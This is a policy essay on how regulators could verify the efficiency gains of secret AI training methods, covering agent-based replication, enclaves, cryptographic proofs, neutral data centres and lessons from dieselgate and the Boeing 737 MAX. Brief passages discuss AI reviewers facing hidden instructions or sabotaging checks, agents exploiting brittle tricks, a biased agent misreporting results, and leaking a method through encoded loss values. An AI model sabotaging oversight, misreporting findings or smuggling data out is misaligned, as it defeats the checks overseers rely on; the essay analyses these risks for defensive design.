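A larger and less controlled exercise had similar problems. It ran for 19 days in 2026, and 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from the ICML conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that an automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers, but only 266 papers (12%) reproduced in full. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

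All these tests reward an agent for matching a known result, so an agent that reproduced an understated gain would pass. Testing how well agents improve a method is a better guide. METR did this by giving agents a recent NanoGPT speedrun record to improve, with up to $10,000 each and 32 H100s. Experiments made up roughly 70–90% of the cost of most runs.

METR then re-ran each claimed improvement more than 40 times. The gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, but Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.8 was cheaper than human researchers for budgets up to about $3,300, and GPT-5.5 for budgets up to about $2,300, although this depends heavily on an uncertain estimate of human costs.

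The speedrun's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Such tuning is unimpressive as research, but it can expose a badly tuned method, and GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants. The agents also found brittle tricks, such as stopping as soon as the model reached the target loss, which could make an honest certificate seem to understate the gain. METR could repeat runs dozens of times because each took less than two minutes, but that would be impractical for a run that cost $14,000.

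Some of the cheapest replications also shrink the experiment. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called Faraday to recreate figures from papers in 60 minutes on one-seventh of an H200, a successor to the H100. Faraday outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of tasks from fields outside its training, according to their own automated scoring. When an experiment was too large, Faraday ran a smaller version, which could miss a gain that appears only in larger models.

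For now, agents look most useful for a first search. An authority could have them try many settings on small models for every filing, then pay people to confirm any gain higher than the one reported and to choose which methods to test at scale. Including agents in the blind trial of known methods would show how often they detect an understated gain. Until then, the low price of each attempt is a poor guide to how much an effective check would cost.

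### Who should pay

Sponsors and volunteers paid for the ICML event. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 participants, and Hugging Face added $4,000 in prizes. If participants used all their credit, the credit and prizes together came to less than $9 per paper, not counting participants' time or what they paid for their agents. Volunteers would be a poor choice for checking restricted methods, because the authority has to keep those methods secret.

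An equal fee for every filing would be simple, and a central fund could pay the checkers, as in Gujarat. But at the earlier estimate, 148 checks would require a fee of about $73,000 on each of the 200 filings. A fee this high would drive many small groups out of permitted research. Academic groups produced 7 of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue, including AdamW, whose published experiments would cost $25 to run today.

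Charging by the compute used in each project would be fairer to small groups, but it would make tuning more expensive and so encourage understated gains. A levy on all the AI chips an organisation owns or rents would avoid this, because the bill would not rise when researchers tuned one method more thoroughly. The levy should also stay the same whether or not the authority selects a filing to check. If a check exposed a hidden result, the penalty could include an extra charge to the researchers.

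Public money would protect checkers from pressure by the firms that pay the largest levies, but governments can cut budgets too. Scher and colleagues would fund their international coalition through contributions from its Executive Council members, initially the United States and China. The council would also adopt the budget by consensus, so either country could block an increase in spending on checks. A multi-year budget, agreed before anyone knows whose filings will be sampled, would make that harder.

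## Measuring a method without disclosing it

Even a well-funded inspector needs access to a method that its inventors, and perhaps their government, want to keep secret. The firm could lose a trade secret if the inspector later joins a competitor, and its country could lose an advantage if the inspector works for a rival state. The method could also spread, because everyone who checks it learns how to train a powerful model with less compute.

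Regulators routinely handle trade secrets, and courts can award compensation when one leaks. The spread of the method is harder to accept because the rule exists to prevent it. Each extra checker makes a wrong certificate less likely but could also leak the method. Suppose three people work on each of the 148 checks in the earlier sampling example, and each has a 1% chance of ever leaking what they learn. The authority should expect four or five leaks. Most would involve ordinary methods and hurt only the firms. But the sample would probably include about four of the five methods with understated gains, and there would be roughly a one in ten chance that at least one of those leaked. Giving every filing to a second team would nearly double that risk.

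Training methods are also easy to carry away because, as Scher points out, algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge. A large model's parameters fill many gigabytes, but an inspector could memorise an optimiser's update rule or the value of one important setting, and a search for storage devices would not detect it.

The economist Kenneth Arrow described a related problem in 1962, now known as Arrow's paradox. A buyer can't judge what an idea is worth without learning it, but after learning it no longer needs to pay. Researchers who file a certificate have the same problem with whoever checks it. One possible way out is for somebody to run the method without reading it and measure how much compute it needs to reach a certain loss. The authority needs to know only that amount and doesn't have to understand the method.

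The poorly tuned method from the earlier example is a useful test case. It is an unpublished optimiser, and its developers have certified its gain at 1.33×. With a better learning rate, the gain would be 1.67×, above the illustrative limit of 1.5×. A good check would find the 1.67× while revealing as little as possible about the optimiser.

### Inspectors at the researchers' site

The simplest option is to send inspectors to work in the researchers' offices, where they could read the code and order whatever training runs they wanted. They would learn the whole method, and skilled inspectors could find the better learning rate. This adds no computing overhead, and governments could start right away. Scher notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would similarly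 let the United States and China place auditors in selected high-risk organisations.

An auditor in an AI laboratory might learn its most valuable methods, while an inspector who watches a power plant run learns little that a rival could use. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues study how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements. They think states could set up inspector-based schemes comparatively quickly, but that security problems and possible unreliability make such schemes a weak basis for an agreement on their own.

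Inspectors could learn less about the method by staying on site without reading the code. They would choose the settings, and the researchers would enter them and report the resulting loss. But the inspectors would have to trust the researchers to run what they asked for, and researchers who wanted to keep the figure at 1.33× could reuse the old learning rate.

### Re-runs in a secure enclave

A secure enclave could remove much of the need for that trust. It is a hardware-protected area of a computer that runs a program the computer's operator cannot read. It encrypts the program's memory, detects tampering and produces an attestation, which is a signed record of the software it loaded. The researchers would send their encrypted code to an enclave and train the model there. The checker would receive only the attestation, the loss and the amount of compute.

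The enclave's overhead is modest. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs with the protection on and off, on one machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Training on all eight chips took 10–13% longer with the protection on, entirely because of the encrypted traffic between chips. The optimiser's certified run of 7.5×10^20 FLOP costs about $1,050 at the earlier price of $2 per H100-hour, so an enclave would add at most about $140. The run would take under three days on eight H100s. The overhead for larger checks is less certain, because Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between machines. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing vendor, and they assumed the enclave was secure.

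The protection also makes a gain harder to measure. It disables detailed timing and profiling tools, because their output could leak information about the protected program. Without them, a checker would struggle to count the operations an unknown optimiser performs, and might have to rely on a counter built into the training software. Estimating compute from chip time could be misleading, because encryption would slow down an optimiser more if it sends more data between chips, making its gain look smaller than it is.

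The hardware is already on the market. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites Google Cloud's documentation for protected virtual machines with H100s, so a regulator could probably rent one today. Whether the protection is strong enough depends on who might attack it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that existing AI chips may not be secure against well-resourced states. This risk matters less when a national regulator checks a start-up than when China and the United States check each other. China would also have to trust hardware designed by Intel and Nvidia. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can verify the entire structure of a leading chip after production without destroying it.

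Like any other re-run, one in a perfect enclave would give 1.33× again and miss the poor tuning.

### Proofs that a training run took place

Cryptography could remove the need to trust a chip maker. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that it carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing the private data in it. The researchers would begin with a commitment, a short fingerprint of their data and starting parameters that prevents them from changing either later. They would then express each training step as a set of algebraic constraints and prove that they know values satisfying all of them. The checker could verify the proof far faster than the researchers could produce it.

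These proofs usually hide the data and parameters but not the calculation, because the checker has to know what the constraints describe. A standard proof of the optimiser's training run would therefore reveal its update rule. The researchers could hide the calculation as well, but the proof would then take even more computing power.

The expense is already the main obstacle. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) measured the time needed to prove a single step of low-rank fine-tuning on a model with 7 billion parameters. Low-rank fine-tuning trains a small add-on to a model and leaves the original parameters fixed. The last column of the table multiplies the $1,050 cost of the optimiser's run by the slowdown reported in that paper.

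| Length of training text | Time to prove one step | Slowdown compared with the plain step | Implied cost of proving the optimiser's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 38 seconds | 5,000× | $5.3 million |
| 512 tokens | 76 seconds | 9,000× | $9.5 million |
| 2,048 tokens | 253 seconds | 11,100× | $11.7 million |

Proving training with the optimiser would probably take more computation than estimated. In low-rank fine-tuning, researchers can make one commitment to the fixed parameters and reuse it at every step, but ordinary training changes all the parameters. *VeriLoRA* (2025), which introduced the system behind these measurements, reports that the commitments alone took 156 to 554 seconds, depending on the model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports the fastest result for fine-tuning, 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, and a laptop could verify each step's proof in under 8 milliseconds.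 Both systems are research prototypes, and neither proves the training of a language model from scratch.

The arithmetic is also different. The systems that Xia and colleagues tested convert a model's numbers to integers or fixed-point values, and it is not yet known whether training works equally well in these formats. An optimiser's gain might therefore differ slightly between the proved run and the run its developers certified.

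Proving something about the finished model takes much less computation. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the trainer commits to the model's parameters before the auditor chooses the test text, so nobody can adjust the model to suit the test. The trainer then proves the model's loss on that text. The proof took 41–59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion, regardless of how long they had been trained. These times cover only the main operations in the model, so a complete proof would take longer.

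This approach would hide an optimiser well, because an optimiser affects how a model learns but not the architecture of the finished model. It would not hide a new architecture, which the auditor has to know. The proof would reliably establish the model's loss, but a certificate also needs the training compute, for which the proof contains no evidence. Developers who trained the model with 6×10^20 FLOP could still claim 7.5×10^20 and certify a gain of 1.33×.

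A compromise is to commit to the whole run but check only parts of it. Xia and colleagues cite a system that records commitments during fine-tuning and later repeats randomly chosen parts on trusted hardware. It added 11–36% overhead to training and, for a model with 14 billion parameters, stored 179–304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. This overhead is manageable, but the method again requires trust in the hardware.

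A proof of the whole run would confirm the figure of 1.33×, but it would not show that the figure would stay below the limit with better tuning. Checkers could ask for a proof of each run in a wider search. The earlier search of 80 runs on the smallest model cost about $230, but proving all of them would cost between $1.2 million and $2.6 million at the slowdowns in the table.

### A data centre that both sides trust

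Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that rival states would build, maintain and guard together. Equipment in the researchers' own data centre would produce commitments to the code and data they used. The researchers would later send the encrypted code and data to the neutral centre, where software would check them against the commitments. The checking state would send its own test programs. Neither side would see the other's material, and only the results would leave the building.

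Joint control makes physical attacks harder than on rented machines, because both sides would inspect the hardware before installation and monitor it continuously. Keeping the tests secret would also help expose understated gains. Researchers who knew that checkers always retuned the learning rate could leave some other setting at a poor value, as with the weight decay in the earlier Kron example. They couldn't plan this way without knowing which settings the checkers would search.

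But a hostile state could write a test program that smuggled the method out in its results. A loss between 2 and 4, reported to four decimal places, can take about 20,000 values, enough to encode about 14 bits. Over 80 runs, the results could carry more than 1,100 bits, or about 140 characters of text, which might be enough for a short update rule. Reporting only whether the gain exceeds the limit would reduce this to one bit per method. The researchers' government could also inspect the test program in advance, but then the tests would no longer be secret. Harack and colleagues recommend more work on ways to show that a private test does what its owner claims.

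The overhead of such a centre is unknown, though the chips would be a minor expense for two governments. At the price Scher and colleagues give for H100s, 128 of them would cost about $4 million. In a year, they could run around 14 of the most thorough searches, at $155,000 of compute each, or many more searches on small models. Inspecting and guarding the building could easily cost more than the chips.

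The centre would also take years to prepare. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after about five years of serious effort. They list a realistic plan for the neutral centre among the research still to be done. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and expect most of the mechanisms they survey to need years of development.

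### AI reviewers that report only a finding

An AI system could read the code so that no human inspector had to. Scher proposes that AI reviewers screen the code, experiment logs and research documents of high-risk organisations and report only findings about compliance. For example, a reviewer might report that some code contains a new training algorithm without describing it. Running the reviewer in an enclave would add little overhead. Asad and Grunseid measured 1–3% for running finished models with a good configuration, though standard software could raise it to 30–40%.

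Programmers already use AI reviewers to find bugs and security flaws, and Scher thinks developers could adapt some of these tools to look for violations. Trusting the results would be harder, because an outside inspector would need to know that the reviewer saw the right code every time. The reviewer would also have to be skilled, resist instructions that researchers had hidden in the files, and not try to sabotage the check.

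An AI reviewer that read the optimiser's code could probably recognise that the method was new and might notice an unusually low learning rate. It could not reliably tell a 1.33× gain from a 1.67× gain without training models. Code review alone is therefore more useful for choosing which certificates to check than for confirming them.

Reviewers could also help after the authority clears a method. Scher suggests reviewing the code of training runs on monitored chips to see whether they use restricted new methods. If clearance covered only the certified settings, a reviewer could compare every later run with the certificate. The optimiser's developers would then need permission to switch to the better learning rate on monitored chips, so they would lose much of the benefit of understating the gain. They could still use the better setting on a small, unmonitored cluster.

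### Tuning a method without seeing it

A checker has to change the optimiser's settings to find the 1.67×, and an enclave would allow this without revealing the code. The researchers would commit to their program before the checker chose the settings. This order, which Liang and colleagues also use for test data, prevents researchers from rewriting the program to suit the test. The checker might see eight settings labelled A to H, each with a permitted range, and receive the loss for every combination tried. A 13% overhead would raise the cost of the 80-run search on the smallest model from $230 to about $260.

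The researchers could defeat this search by leaving the most important setting off the list and writing its value directly into the code. To counter this, software could find every number in the program and let the checker change all of them. With 40 numbers instead of eight, the same kind of search would take 400 runs and cost about $1,300. It would also be less efficient than ordinary tuning, because a checker who doesn't know what a number does can't guess a sensible range for it.

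Deliberate handicaps would be even harder to find. The program could include a hidden instruction that made training worse whenever the learning rate rose above the certified value. A checker outside the enclave would see only that higher learning rates gave poor results, which might also happen in a program with no handicap, so somebody would have to read the code to rule one out.

An AI agent could do both jobs inside the enclave. It would read the program, look for hidden settings and handicaps, tune the optimiser and report the highest gain it found. The authority could then delete that copy of the agent and everything it had learned. A human checker can't be made to forget a restricted method, so using an agent might offer the best protection against the method spreading, but this arrangement is untested. METR's speedrun experiment showed that agents can improve a training recipe, but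 not how often they would expose a deliberately understated gain.

The United States and China might not trust each other's agents, but each could supply its own, and both could act on the higher result. A biased agent could falsely report no gain, but it could not fake a high one, because the centre could rerun the settings that produced it before reporting anything. So each side would need to trust only its own agent to search properly. The centre would still have to limit what the agents could report, since either one could try to leak the method.

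Such an agent would be dangerous under the agreement. Scher considers rules to stop developers from training AI systems good enough to automate restricted research, for example by requiring new models to score below a set level on tests of AI research ability. An agent that could tune an unfamiliar optimiser better than its inventors might well exceed that level. The authority would need an exemption to use the agent, and would need to guard it as carefully as the methods it checked.

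The authority would need to protect the result too. If it told the developers which learning rate produced 1.67×, it would give them a better version of a method the agreement is meant to stop. But if it told them only that the gain was above 1.5×, they would have no way to challenge the finding. The centre could let an appeal panel watch it repeat the winning run without seeing the settings, though this might not satisfy the developers.

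### Managed access and secrecy law

Technical protection will be incomplete for years, so the law would have to cover some of the gaps. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers one model. Under the convention, inspectors can visit a site at short notice because another country suspects a violation, which is called a challenge inspection. Rules on managed access let the inspected state protect sensitive information during the visit. It may remove confidential papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. If it limits access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion by other means.

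Checking only whether listed chemicals are present is much like reporting only whether a gain exceeds the limit. But chemical inspectors know which substances they are looking for and can often find them without learning how the rest of the plant works. Someone checking an unpublished optimiser has no such list and may need to examine the parts that researchers most want to hide. The chemical rules are also partly untested, since no state has ever used its right to a challenge inspection, according to Scher.

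The convention's confidentiality annex requires staff of the inspecting organisation to sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it, but the organisation isn't liable if they break them. Five years might be enough to protect an ordinary trade secret in AI, where methods quickly become outdated. It would be too short for a prohibited method, because the halt that Scher and colleagues envisage could last for decades.

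Under the "born secret" doctrine of the US Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works for a private company and has never seen a government document. Anyone who discloses it without permission can be fined or imprisoned. Unlike a secrecy agreement for inspectors, a similar law for AI would also bind the optimiser's inventors.

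This doctrine would be awkward to apply to a limit on gain. People can usually tell whether a document is about nuclear weapons, but nobody knows whether a training method exceeds 1.5× until somebody has tuned and tested it. The law would have to either make every new training method secret until the authority cleared it or let researchers publish a dangerous method before anyone had measured its gain. The first option would be safer but would cover much harmless work. A shorter embargo only on methods that show early signs of a large gain might be a reasonable compromise.

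Courts might also strike down such a law. Scher and colleagues say it is unresolved whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The Supreme Court might have ruled on whether the doctrine violates freedom of speech, but the government dropped the case.

Secrecy laws could obstruct checking. Under US export rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreign person counts as an export and requires a licence. If these rules covered the optimiser, American researchers could need a licence before a Chinese inspector looked at their code. Drafters would have to exempt authorised checkers or ensure that foreign checkers received only a result.

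### Reporting an accidental discovery

Some researchers will exceed the limit by accident. The optimiser's developers might find the better learning rate during permitted work and realise that their gain is 1.67×. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires each country to set up secure infrastructure for reporting and containing such inadvertent discoveries. The possible templates they suggest are US Department of Energy procedures for sensitive data and government instructions for handling spills of classified information.

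However, other parts of the draft would spread what researchers reported. Each country must share these reports with the Research Controls division of the agreement's technical body, where every member country has a representative. The technical body must then give everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. The draft also requires the body to take precautions to protect commercial and state secrets, but those precautions can't keep a secret from the two governments most likely to want it. If an American laboratory described the optimiser in its report, the Chinese government would receive the description.

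Governments that share intelligence often agree that the recipient can't pass it on without the supplier's permission. Scher and colleagues suggest this rule to protect secrets during verification, but it conflicts with their requirement to share everything with both powers. That requirement exists because neither power would trust a body that could hide evidence of cheating.

The drafters could resolve most of the conflict by limiting what a report contains. The developers could report the measured gain, the scale of the experiment and a cryptographic commitment to the code, while the code stayed in a sealed enclave in their own country. Both governments would learn that somebody had found a method with a gain of 1.67×, but not how it worked. If either government later suspected that the developers were still using the method, inspectors could check the code from a suspect training run against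 the commitment. An exact match would be strong evidence of a violation, but code with even a small change would no longer match, so somebody would still have to judge whether two versions were the same method.

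## A national regulator as the measurer

A national regulator could have the legal right to see two versions of a program, which any measurer needs in order to judge whether they are the same method. It could also order a firm to hand over its records, punish it for a false certificate and employ staff who already hold security clearances. But it would depend on the firms for expertise, and its government might prefer a low figure for the gain at the country's leading laboratory.

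A regulator's legal powers help most when researchers have made a better run and not reported it. A private auditor sees only what the firm agrees to show, but a regulator could demand every training log and compare the logs with the cluster's usage records. A missing run would show up as unexplained chip time. If nobody made the better run, the regulator would have to tune the method itself.

A regulator would also see every certificate filed in the country. If three laboratories report gains of about 1.6× for similar optimisers and a fourth reports 1.2×, the regulator would have an obvious reason to check the fourth. Staff could try settings learned from one firm on another firm's method, without telling either firm where the idea came from. After a few years, they might know enough good settings to reduce the inventors' advantage in tuning.

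Secrets are easier to keep within one country. A domestic inspector needs no export licence to read the code, and criminal law already covers leaks of classified information. Foreign governments would learn only the result, though they might not believe it.

Finding people who can do the work would be harder. In a 2025 interview cited in the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. Tuning an existing method takes less skill than building such a model, so Scher's estimate of thousands or tens of thousands of relevant researchers is a better guide to the supply of checkers. Even so, the regulator would have to recruit many of them from the firms it checks.

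A more serious objection is that the government has its own interest in the result. Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory each have a method with a true gain of 1.67×. If only the American regulator finds this, only the American laboratory has to stop. Each government can therefore gain an advantage by measuring leniently, whatever the other does. A government that fears the technology, or wants the agreement to last, has a reason to measure honestly, but its reason to measure leniently may be stronger. Regulators of cars and aircraft have faced a milder version of this conflict.

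### Type approval before and after Volkswagen

Before a new car model can go on sale in the European Union, a national authority has to certify that it meets safety and pollution rules. Approval in one member state is valid in all of them. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) describes how the system worked before 2015. Carmakers chose the technical service that carried out the tests, and most testing took place in the carmakers' own laboratories. They could test a model many times before inviting the technical service to the final test. The authorities and technical services did only the checks the law required, and the fees they charged were a significant part of their revenue.

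In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of violating American emission standards. The company then admitted that 11 million diesel vehicles worldwide contained a "defeat device". This software detected laboratory tests and turned on the emission controls, then turned them off on the road. In 2011 the European Commission's research centre had already reported a large gap between laboratory and road emissions. But none of the four national authorities at a later parliamentary hearing had checked cars outside the approval test, according to *See, hear, speak no evil*, a briefing by the campaign group Transport & Environment.

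Volkswagen accepted a $1.45 billion civil penalty and a $2.8 billion criminal fine in the United States, but by February 2019 no EU member state had penalised any manufacturer for breaking the type-approval rules. The Commission opened proceedings against Germany, Spain, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom for not penalising Volkswagen, and against Italy for failing to address concerns about Fiat Chrysler. Volkswagen did agree to pay €1 billion on other legal grounds to the German state of Lower Saxony, which is one of the company's largest shareholders.

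The German and Italian cases fit the suspicion that governments protect their own carmakers. Luxembourg has no large carmaker to protect, so fees and a habit of minimal checking probably explain part of the failure. The United States penalized a foreign company, which doesn't show how strict it would be with an American one.

The main fault lay in how the tests were repeated, rather than in self-testing. American manufacturers run their own approval tests, and the authorities repeat 15% of them, some chosen at random and some by risk. But a repeat in the laboratory could not expose software designed to pass laboratory tests. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads. Their test was closer to a re-measurement than to a re-run like the laboratory repeat, because they chose conditions for which the manufacturer had not prepared.

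The EU's reforms changed both the test and the oversight of national authorities:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Approval test for nitrogen oxides | Laboratory only | Laboratory and road |
| Official checks of cars already on the market | Limited | At least one car per 40,000 registered each year, and never fewer than five |
| EU oversight of national authorities | None specific to type approval | Commission reviews their work, and other authorities may evaluate it |
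| EU penalties for carmakers | None | Up to €30,000 per vehicle, unless a member state has already imposed a fine |

The road test clearly reduced emissions. By November 2018, 463 diesel models on the German market had met a road limit of 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, while earlier cars under the same Euro 6 standard had averaged about 450. The European Court of Auditors did not try to judge whether the reforms as a whole had solved the problem, but it warned that carmakers might design cars for the road test's conditions, which exclude very cold weather and aggressive driving. Some of the sampling rules are also weak. Only a fifth of the cars selected for market checks need an emissions test, which in the Netherlands would mean about three cars a year. The Commission's research centre, however, planned to test 40 to 50 models itself.

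The rule on penalties also leaves a gap, because a lenient government could impose a small fine and so prevent the Commission from imposing a larger one. Transport & Environment's *Dieselgate inquiry backs establishment of EU testing regulator* reports that the parliamentary inquiry supported a separate EU testing agency. But Parliament did not adopt the idea, and the Greens/EFA group called the result insufficient in *A step in the right direction*.

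Carmakers also once had a reason to overstate their emissions. The EU planned to set its carbon dioxide targets after 2021 as percentage cuts from figures in a new laboratory test, so a higher starting point would make the targets easier to meet. The Commission examined 114 vehicles and found that carmakers' declared values were on average 4.5% above the measured ones, and as much as 15% above. It chose to use the measured values instead.

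A regulator of gain could face a similar problem if it updated the baseline from certificates. Suppose the optimiser in the running example, certified at 7.5×10^20 FLOP, became the new baseline. Its developers could then switch to the better learning rate, which needs 6×10^20 FLOP, and truthfully certify a further gain of 1.25×. Each filing would be under the 1.5× limit, but the combined gain would be 1.67×. To prevent this, the regulator would have to tune each new baseline itself.

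### Delegated certification at Boeing

The American aviation regulator faced a conflict with a domestic company. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Congressional investigators blamed failures by Boeing's engineers, deception by the company and significant errors in government oversight (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*).

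The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees, so it does not need to match the engineering staff of a company like Boeing. These authorised representatives check designs against the FAA's requirements, but Boeing pays them. AirInsight, an aviation analysis site, quotes the House committee's finding that this creates "inherent conflicts of interest". Several times, the representatives failed to disclose important information to the FAA. Business Jet Traveler reports that in 2016 one of them raised concerns inside Boeing but did not pass them on to the FAA, and that the design did not change adequately.

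Boeing also didn't tell the FAA that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee called the omission inexcusable but found that no rule had required disclosure. Under a limit on gain, researchers could similarly keep an inconvenient training run to themselves unless the law required them to report it.

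Boeing is the only American maker of large airliners and competes with Europe's Airbus, so the government had an interest in its success. The published findings give more direct evidence that the FAA depended on Boeing than that it deliberately protected the company. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) refers to "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which either could have caused. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report.

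Congress changed the rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers now have to disclose safety-critical information. The FAA approves the individuals who act on its behalf, and companies may not interfere with their work. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical design feature, it has to review the assumptions about how pilots will respond.

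The Act kept delegation, presumably because the FAA could not do all the work itself. The agency took over the final inspection and approval of each new 737 MAX in 2019, but in September 2025 it let Boeing resume some of this work, alternating weeks with the FAA. An AI regulator with too few experts might also rely on the laboratory's own staff. The regulator could at least approve these staff individually, require them to report directly to it, and repeat some of their measurements.

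### What differs for a training method

The EU's most useful reform, testing products already in use, is hard to copy when a training method is unpublished. The nearest equivalent is to compare later training runs with the certified settings, as described earlier.

An understated gain may also cause no visible harm for years, whereas two crashes in five months forced regulators to re-examine the 737 MAX. If a laboratory secretly trains with 40% less compute, it produces a more capable model, but outsiders could attribute the improvement to better data or more chips.

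Software has some advantages over cars for the regulator. An exact copy of the program can stay in a sealed archive, and checkers can retest it when somebody discovers a better way to tune it. They also avoid a problem in car testing, where production cars can differ from the prototype.

A country would probably have a stronger interest in lax checks on AI than on diesel cars or aircraft. Understating a gain could give it a military or economic advantage while spreading much of the danger to everyone else. Diesel fumes and unsafe aircraft harmed the regulators' own citizens, and the checks still failed. These two cases show that regulators can miss or tolerate violations even without that incentive, but they can't show how much worse the problem would be with it.

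### Powers that already exist

No current rule requires anyone to measure the gain from a research result. The rules do show how far legislators have let companies measure themselves and choose who checks them.

| Rule | What somebody estimates or checks | Who does it | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notification | A model's training compute | The company | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | A model's risks, or the company's compliance | The Commission or experts it appoints | Yes, if the Commission opens an evaluation |
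| Illinois, from 2028 | Compliance with rules on safety frameworks | An auditor hired by the company | Yes, for large developers |
| California SB 813 | An AI system's risks | A private verifier designated by the state | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Companies' internal controls | Outside auditors | No |

The EU's compute rule comes closest to the subject. A company has two weeks to notify the Commission after a general-purpose model meets the 10^25 FLOP threshold, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines let companies choose how to estimate the compute. The estimate must be accurate to within 30% "in the providers' best judgement", and the company must document its method and assumptions.

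A 30% margin is reasonable for deciding which models need attention, but it is too wide for a limit on gain. Suppose a company reports 1.0×10^21 FLOP for the baseline and 7×10^20 for the new method, for a gain of 1.43×. If each figure could be wrong by 30% in either direction, the true gain could be anywhere from 0.77× to 2.65×. In practice the uncertainty would be smaller, because using the same counting method for both runs would cancel many of the errors. A rule on gain would still need to specify that method.

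The guidelines also exclude exploratory research from the total, including experiments that lead to more efficient training techniques. Such a technique can keep a model below the threshold. With a gain of 1.67×, a run of 6×10^24 FLOP could match a baseline run of 10^25 FLOP without triggering the automatic presumption of systemic risk, although the Commission may still designate the model on other grounds.

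Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a company to withdraw a model and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may evaluate a model on two grounds, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*: to check compliance when a company's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks across the EU. Detailed rules on access, outside experts and confidentiality took effect on 10 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* reports that a draft of those rules let the Commission request source code, model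 parameters and access to infrastructure.

Access of that kind would provide much of what a re-measurement needs. But the Commission has the power to evaluate a company's model, and a new optimiser is not a model. Legislators would have to extend the power to training methods, including those a laboratory has tried only in small experiments.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to have yearly independent audits from 2028 if they have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 operations. The auditor checks whether the developer has published, followed and updated a plan for managing catastrophic risks, among other duties. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as plants did under the old system in Gujarat, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

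Auditors get access to the materials they reasonably need. The developer may require them to work on its premises and forbid them to copy or remove anything. If legislators used this model to measure gain, the training runs for a check might have to take place on the developer's computers. The revenue threshold would also exempt start-ups and university groups, which can discover efficient methods without much money.

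The Illinois penalties would be far too low to enforce a limit on gain. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the earlier example, understating a gain was worth $10 million, so a firm would profit even if the authority caught it every time, unless it also lost the project.

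California has two new laws on auditors. SB 813 creates a voluntary system in which the state designates "independent verification organizations". Applicants may propose their own metrics and methods, and the companies they assess may pay them (enacted text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 sets up a public registry of auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out audits that state law relies on for compliance (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

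### Could the national AI institutes do it?

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already test advanced models for their governments, so either would be a natural place for a measurement laboratory. It is clearer how the UK institute would get enough compute, because it can use Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips roughly comparable to H100s. The most expensive search in the earlier estimates, at $155,000 or about 77,500 H100-hours, would occupy the whole machine for 14 hours. A year's programme of 148 such searches would take nearly three months, so the government would have to take a lot of machine time from other scientists or buy more chips. Searches on smaller models would need far less compute.

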